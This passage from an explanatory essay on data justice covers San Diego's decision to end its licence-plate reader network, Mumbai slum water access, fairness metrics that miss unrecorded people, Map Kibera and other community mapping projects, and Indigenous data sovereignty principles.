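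The number of searches rose by about 74% between the two years, while the number of cases rose by 23%, so police made more searches for each success. The extra searches weren't necessarily wasted, since several officers may search for the same car. The two investigations described above depended on different parts of the system. A hotlist alert needs only an instant comparison, so the city could in principle delete every plate that doesn't match. Checking an alibi requires a record of someone's movements from before he was a suspect. Police said effective investigations require keeping records for at least 30 days, but their totals don't separate cases that needed the stored records from those that needed only an alert.

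It is much less clear whether the readers prevented crime. Vehicle thefts fell by more than 21% in the year of installation and by another 22% in 2025, a combined drop of about 38%. Police acknowledge that it is difficult to determine whether the readers caused this. They had not recorded basic measures beforehand, such as how long cases took to resolve, and the advisory board found the benefits hard to assess without historical data. In an independent randomized trial in two Virginia jurisdictions, published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues found that patrols with car-mounted readers did not significantly reduce crime in hot spots. The trial involved only a few patrol cars, though, and a fixed network of 500 cameras might work differently.

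### Why the council changed its mind

In December 2025, after nearly six hours of public comment and discussion, the council voted 5–3 to keep the readers and 6–2 to keep the streetlight cameras, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). Eleven months later, it voted 7–0, with two members absent, to stop using the readers and 5–2 to stop using the streetlight cameras.

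The reports about internal affairs can't fully explain the change, because opponents already had a majority. Hector Peralta, whose arts organization belongs to the coalition, said in *Another Big Win Against Flock in San Diego* (Varela, 2026) that four of the nine members had opposed the readers and the coalition needed one more. Stephen Whitburn became the fifth opponent on October 13. Peralta says Whitburn cited the detention of US citizens and people's fear that the cameras would be used against them, so the federal immigration crackdown probably played a large part in his decision.

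Five votes might not have been enough to end the contract, because Mayor Todd Gloria, who had supported the readers, could veto the decision, as Bowen (2026) noted in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*. After the news about the tracked woman, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert also withdrew their support, which made the majority veto-proof. The council president moved the annual review forward from December, and Gloria said he wouldn't use his veto. Without the scandal, the council might still have voted to end the contract, but the mayor could have blocked it.

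The coalition's clearest influence came through its ordinance, which required the annual review at which the council withdrew authorization and forced police to publish the searches and errors that critics cited. Members had also spent years bringing people to meetings. But the coalition lost in 2023 and again in 2025, so its arguments alone evidently weren't enough. By 2026, those arguments matched what council members were hearing about immigration raids and about Flock in other cities.

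### Other California cities

Santa Cruz's city council voted 6–1 in January 2026 to end its Flock contract but did not rule out a replacement system. Santa Cruz Local (2026) reports that outside agencies had accessed local plate data on behalf of federal law enforcement, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement. San José Spotlight (2026) reports that Mountain View's council voted unanimously to stop using Flock after the city's police chief disclosed that unauthorized agencies had searched its data for more than a year.

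KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026) reports that San Jose's council was also unanimous, but it voted in March to keep the readers with tighter rules. Mayor Matt Mahan argued that safeguards would let the city keep using the technology responsibly. In San Francisco, a June police audit found that federal and out-of-state agencies had improperly searched the city's data. The police chief told the police commission that the cameras had helped but had also caused concern, according to Mission Local (2026).

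All these cities were subject to the same state restrictions on sharing, so it is hard to treat a written rule as enough protection. Still, police disclosed the problems in Mountain View and San Francisco, so internal checks can work, even if late. In *Time to break up with license plate readers*, written for the ACLU of Northern California, Hidalgo (2026) argues that privacy laws can limit the harm but only getting rid of the readers would remove it. San Jose's council took the opposite position. Researchers could now compare car thefts and solved cases in San Jose and San Diego, which would be better evidence than either city's own totals.

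San Diego appears to be the largest US city to shut down a fixed network of plate readers. Most officers lost access by noon the next day, and Flock disconnected its services that week. The council also renewed dozens of other police technologies at the same meeting, which fits the Los Angeles organizers' warning that oversight laws can legitimize surveillance. Peralta told Varela that police still have readers on patrol cars. Police also belong to a regional network of databases that he says the Department of Homeland Security can use. In October, they proposed sending drones to emergency calls.

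## Community mapping of informal settlements: the harm of missing data

People in informal settlements, neighborhoods built without legal title to the land, often complain that their city keeps too few records about them, whereas San Diego's campaigners wanted their city to keep fewer records of where people went. The city may have no official record of homes in a settlement, and may therefore provide no water, clinics or protection from eviction.

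About 12,000 people live in Kaula Bandar, a settlement on a dock in Mumbai, India. It is more than 50 years old but "non-notified", meaning no level of government recognizes it, so its residents can't legally connect to the city's water supply. Subbaraman and Murthy (2015) report in *The right to water in the slums of Mumbai, India* that residents paid a median of 135 rupees (about $2) per 1,000 liters in 2012, more than 40 times the standard charge in recognized settlements. Many used less than 20 liters a day, too little for basic hygiene. Infants died at more than twice the rate of infants in other Mumbai slums, but Kaula Bandar also had no sewers, so the comparison doesn't show how many deaths were due to the water.

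Officials know that Kaula Bandar exists. Every few months they raid it and confiscate the pumps that vendors use to tap city pipes. But its residents are missing from the records that would entitle them to services. More data about them wouldn't necessarily change that, because a city that has to serve every settlement it recognizes has a reason to limit how many it recognizes.

In December 2014 the Bombay High Court ordered Mumbai to extend water access to non-notified settlements, after years of litigation by the campaign group Pani Haq Samiti. The court separated the right to water from rights over land. But the court has no jurisdiction over land owned by the central government, which includes Kaula Bandar.

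Until the city launched a broader policy, "Water for All", in 2022, only structures it had mapped could get a water connection, according to *BMC's 'Water For All' Policy Fails To Deliver Tap Connections To Thousands* (Parab-Pandit, 2025). By July 2025 the city had granted 15,375 permissions and made 7,868 connections, while two to three million of its people live in non-notified settlements. At least five applicants have to apply together, and each needs proof of occupancy such as an electricity bill or a ration card. Electricity bills are hard to produce in a place like Kaula Bandar, which has no legal electricity either.

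### Why a fairness metric misses people without records

A fairness metric can't count mistakes about people who aren't in the dataset. Suppose that in an invented city, 1,000 households in Westside and 1,000 in Riverbank, an informal settlement, need a water connection. The city has records of every Westside household but only 200 in Riverbank, and its software approves 90% of the recorded households in each place.

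| | Westside | Riverbank |
|---|---|---|
| Households that need a connection | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Households in the city's records | 1,000 | 200 |
| Households approved | 900 | 180 |
| Share approved, of those in the records | 90% | 90% |
| Share approved, of everyone in need | 90% | 18% |

An auditor who had only the city's records would conclude that the software treats both places equally.

Fairness researchers have tried to correct for missing people by giving more weight to recorded people who resemble them. Suppose that 200 of the Riverbank households own their homes and 800 rent. The records include 150 owners, of whom the software approves 144, and 50 renters, of whom it approves 36. Each recorded owner then counts as 200 ÷ 150 = 1.33 households, and each recorded renter as 800 ÷ 50 = 16. The weighted approval rate is 76.8%, so the software would serve Riverbank worse than Westside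 even if the city recorded everyone.

To do this, the auditor must know from another source that Riverbank has 800 renters, and must assume that the recorded renters resemble those missing. If the records included no renters, there would be nobody to weight. In 2018 Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou showed that a model adjusted to be fair on records shaped by a biased policy can still be unfair to the wider population. They also used reweighting to estimate the remaining unfairness where suitable outside data existed.

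Other researchers measure under-representation directly. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, found that two standard collections of face photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. Such measurements also require an outside standard for comparison. In an informal settlement, researchers may have to create one. *A System for Household Enumeration and Re-identification in Densely Populated Slums* explains that the lack of street addresses makes it difficult even to find the same household twice.

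*Multidimensional Measurement of Household Water Poverty in a Mumbai Slum* (Subbaraman, Nolan and colleagues, 2015) describes a household survey in Kaula Bandar. The team listed 3,416 structures, picked 1,010 at random, and dropped 420 that were unoccupied or weren't homes. Young people, most of them from the settlement, then surveyed 521 households. The price of water was the factor most strongly associated with using too little of it.

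The team also held six focus groups and 40 interviews. One woman said, "Every day we need to decide whether we want food or water." Another said her son had failed an economics paper because he spent the day fetching water. The survey measured how common the shortage was, and the interviews revealed harms that a test for bacteria would have missed.

### Mapping projects in four cities

In 2019 Richard Heeks and Satyarupa Shekhar published a study of four projects that gathered data on poor urban communities. They assessed how equally each project spread its benefits, using the framework described earlier, which covers procedure, rights, results and social structure. They also followed the data along what they call the "information value chain", in which people collect data, turn it into a map or a table, and use it to make a decision and act on it. A project can produce an excellent map and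 change nothing if nobody acts on it.

| Project | Who collected the data | Intended use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map Kibera, Nairobi, Kenya (2009) | Young residents | Planning services | More government resources for schools, mostly state-run ones |
| Our Pune Our Budget, India (2006) | Students or outside staff | A city budget based on need | Local politicians undid the budget |
| Solo Kota Kita, Indonesia (2010) | Students or outside staff | Neighborhood meetings about spending | Spending still favored less poor areas |
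| Transparent Chennai, India (2009) | Students or outside staff | Planning shelters, toilets and other services | The city built 15 homeless shelters, when the data showed a need for 75 |

Residents were less involved at each later stage of the work. Outside professionals usually processed the data, and officials, charities and aid agencies used it. Only the project in Solo planned for residents to use the results themselves, as a "mini-atlas" of each neighborhood. Wealthier residents dominated the meetings, partly because poorer residents had less time, less confidence or trouble reading.

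Heeks and Shekhar conclude that residents benefited but outside organizations benefited more. Residents gained some services, better knowledge of what was nearby, and pride in seeing their neighborhood on a map. The organizations running the projects gained skills, contacts and influence, and often published summaries or maps while keeping control of the full dataset. International donors paid for maps, which they could show quickly, but were much less willing to pay for the slow work of getting officials to use them.

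The evidence came from project evaluations, other researchers' fieldwork and nine interviews, all with senior people in the organizations that ran the projects. Shekhar worked for a group involved in Transparent Chennai. Such people have little reason to exaggerate how much their own organizations gained, so this part of the conclusion is fairly credible. They are less able to know what residents gained, because nobody recorded outcomes such as a mother finding a clinic on a poster and taking her child there.

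The study's further claim, that the projects probably increased inequality, is weaker. In Pune, slums had 40% of the population and received 10% of the budget. That is very unequal, but without the earlier figure it doesn't show that inequality increased. If slums had received 5% before the projects, the gap would have narrowed. Heeks and Shekhar acknowledge that qualitative research can't measure this exactly, but they still think the projects were worthwhile because poor residents ended up better off.

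### Map Kibera

Estimates of Kibera's population range from about 250,000 to one million. The higher figure appears in the World Economic Forum's *What a road tells us about one of Africa's oldest slums* (2016). Most maps once left this part of Nairobi blank because the settlement was considered illegal, according to *Mapping the Marginalised* (Hagen and Stuart, 2015). The government didn't collect basic statistics there or provide services such as water and sewers.

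Erica Hagen and Mikel Maron, two American activists, started Map Kibera in October 2009 with a small grant. They trained 13 young residents to record locations with GPS devices and add them to OpenStreetMap, a free online map that anyone can edit. In 2010 UNICEF paid for a second round, which covered health, education, security, and water and sanitation. The mappers recorded clinics, schools, public toilets, water points, dangerous places and informal pharmacies. The project also started a video group and a news service based on text messages.

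Two researchers examined the project in late 2010. According to Berdou's *Mediating Voices and Communicating Realities*, the founders had expected people to volunteer, as open-source programmers do, to learn skills and contribute to something useful. But the mappers had rent to pay, and one was supporting a 19-year-old brother. The founders soon began paying them a small stipend for collecting data, which the people doing the texting and video work resented.

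Musyoki (2010), in *Reflection on Map Kibera Methodology from a Participatory Perspective*, reports on discussions with about 35 people connected with Map Kibera. "Our role was to collect data and feed it to the computer," one mapper said, adding that no one knew what happened afterwards. The mappers had about a month to map all four subjects. Few printed copies of the maps existed at first, although many residents had no internet access, and a local opinion leader said that ordinary people in Kibera knew little or nothing about the project.

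It is unclear how much the mappers decided. The Communication Initiative's *Open Mapping from the Ground Up*, a summary of Hagen's later report, describes them as choosing what to map. But the mappers told Musyoki that a small group of stakeholders had chosen the issues. Both accounts could be true if the summary refers to the original map and the mappers were talking about the 2010 round. Either way, the project fell short of participatory action research, in which the mappers would have discussed the map's purpose before making it.

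The map's clearest effect was on schools. The district education officer had expected Kibera to have about 100, and the map showed more than 330. *Open mapping from the ground up* (Hagen, 2017) reports that government and charities increased resources and targeted them better. The education officer credited the project with improving trust between schools and her office, and some aid organizations redirected their water services. Hagen co-founded the project and relied partly on interviews with its staff and clients, so her account is probably favorable, but anyone could check the officer's estimate against the map. The extra government resources went mainly to the quarter of schools that the state already ran, so the informal schools that had been missing from official records gained least.

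The mappers went on to build a website of schools and later moved on to Mathare and Kangemi, two other parts of Nairobi, according to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Map Kibera*. Later maps covered sewer lines and streetlights, according to RESET's *Map Kibera*. In July 2026, trainees on a separate mapping course walked through two areas of Kibera to check a map of waste that nobody had revisited since 2020, according to OpenStreetMap. People in Kibera rebuild often, so a map can become outdated in six years, but donors rarely want to fund updates.

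### What the maps exposed

Some of Kibera's informal pharmacies sell stolen drugs. If officials used the map to find and close them, residents would lose a source of medicine. For this reason, several pharmacies and schools didn't want to be on the map. The danger came from accurate entries, so checking the data more carefully would have increased it. In Chennai, entire settlements refused to take part because they thought attention would make eviction more likely.

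The political scientist James Scott used "legibility" to describe how states simplify and standardize information about people to govern them. Officials can use the same map to plan a water pipe or a demolition. The trainees in Kibera used their 2026 data to study flood risk, which could help residents prepare. But D+C reports that when Nairobi's government relocated people from riverbanks after severe flooding, many relocations resembled evictions, with police involved and no compensation.

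Map Kibera decided not to collect data on demolitions and evictions. Its leaders feared that the data would set off protests, which the authorities would suppress violently, and that the government would shut the project down. These were serious risks, but the decision left residents facing eviction without information they badly needed. In 2016 a Kibera resident went to court over a planned road, complaining that young men had marked its route using an undated, unsigned survey map. He won a temporary injunction. Michigan Public (2013) reported that a community map can serve as evidence against eviction, so residents with a dated map of their own would be in a stronger position.

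Another Nairobi group, Pamoja Trust, took the opposite approach after the authorities evicted about 7,000 people from the Kariobangi settlement in May 2020, according to Esri Eastern Africa's *Nairobi* (2024). It worked with the Cadasta Foundation, a nonprofit specializing in land rights technology, to map six places the government planned to clear. Their *Rapid Mapping of Areas Marked for Demolitions* estimates that evictions there could affect more than 71,000 people.

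Governments can also map a settlement without asking its residents. In Mumbai and Delhi, families who lose their homes to a development qualify for rehousing only if they can prove that they arrived before a cutoff date. *Seeing Settlements from Space* (Krishnan, 2025) found that officials use old satellite images to reject such claims. In 2021, Mumbai asked companies to propose an automated system that would compare images taken every five years from 1995 to 2015 and every year after that.

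Suppose a family built its house in 1997 and the cutoff is January 1, 2000. The house isn't in the 1995 image. If the next image is from March 2000, it will show the house but not whether it was there before the cutoff. The software may also treat a new roof as a new building. Officials don't share the exact images with the people affected, so those people can't check them. A statistician could compare these mistakes across groups if she knew when each house was built. But even an error-free system would help the city clear the homes of everyone who arrived after the cutoff. Krishnan suggests using the same images to see where cities are growing and plan public housing there.

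*The Urban Data Justice Case Study Collection*, a more recent publication from the Global Development Institute, found a similar wariness. Its ten case studies from Latin America, Africa and Asia describe growing resistance to datafication in marginalized urban communities.

### The Advancing Data Justice project

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, worked with the Global Partnership on AI, a government-backed international initiative, to broaden data justice beyond its mostly Western origins. Their project had 12 partner organizations: four working in Africa (AfroLeadership, CIPESA, CIPIT and WOUGNET), three in Latin America (GobLab UAI, Internet Bolivia and ITS Rio) and five in Asia and the Pacific (Digital Empowerment Foundation, Digital Natives Academy, Digital Rights Foundation, EngageMedia and Open Data China).

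The project's literature review, *Advancing data justice research and practice*, holds that the meaning of data justice depends on context, so it offers six "pillars" as priorities to think through instead of a single definition. People in Kibera might use them to ask questions like these.

| Pillar | A question about Map Kibera |
|---|---|
| Power | Who decided what the map would include? |
| Equity | Should anyone have recorded the informal pharmacies? |
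| Access | How can residents without the internet use the map? |
| Identity | Does the map make Kibera look like nothing but a dangerous place? |
| Participation | Do the mappers also decide how people use the data? |
| Knowledge | Does an official trust a resident's account as much as a satellite image? |

The project also produced guidelines for policymakers, developers and affected communities. The guide for communities is meant to help people with or without technical training question data systems that affect them. The 12 partners evaluated the guidelines, and their answers to an online survey helped to shape the pillars. Their feedback is useful because they know local conditions, but they are the project's own collaborators. A stronger test would be whether a tenants' group or a village council had used the guide to get a record removed or a plan changed.

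### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty is one approach to deciding who holds the data once people are counted. It is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern the collection, ownership and use of data about their members, lands and cultures. It developed partly because governments and researchers had long studied Indigenous communities and kept the results.

In the late 1990s, First Nations in Canada set out the principles of ownership, control, access and possession, known as OCAP. Under these principles, a First Nation collectively owns information about its community, as a person owns personal information. It controls research from beginning to end, and its members can see data about themselves no matter who keeps it. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three principles easier to enforce. If a university keeps the only copy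 of a health survey, a community that objects to a new use has to rely on the university to comply.

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote them to complement the FAIR principles for scientific data, which don't address who benefits from the data.

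This would be a large change for the projects that Heeks and Shekhar studied, where outside organizations usually held the full dataset. It also conflicts with the open-source ideals behind Map Kibera. The map was free for everyone, so the education officer and the aid agencies could use it, but an official looking for pharmacies to close could use it too.

The principle would be difficult to apply in Kibera because Kibera, unlike most First Nations, has no government that can speak for it. The local opinion leader warned Musyoki that the community isn't homogeneous. Even within the project, the mappers at first resisted including the text-message and video groups in the trust that was to take it over. A landlord and a tenant may also disagree about whether to record who lives in a building.

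A more modest arrangement might still work, in which representatives from each of Kibera's villages publish the locations of schools and toilets but keep the list of pharmacies to themselves. Transparent Chennai did something similar when it recorded the problems of informal waste-pickers but left out their locations and legal status. Neither arrangement would give residents control over the satellite images that a city buys.
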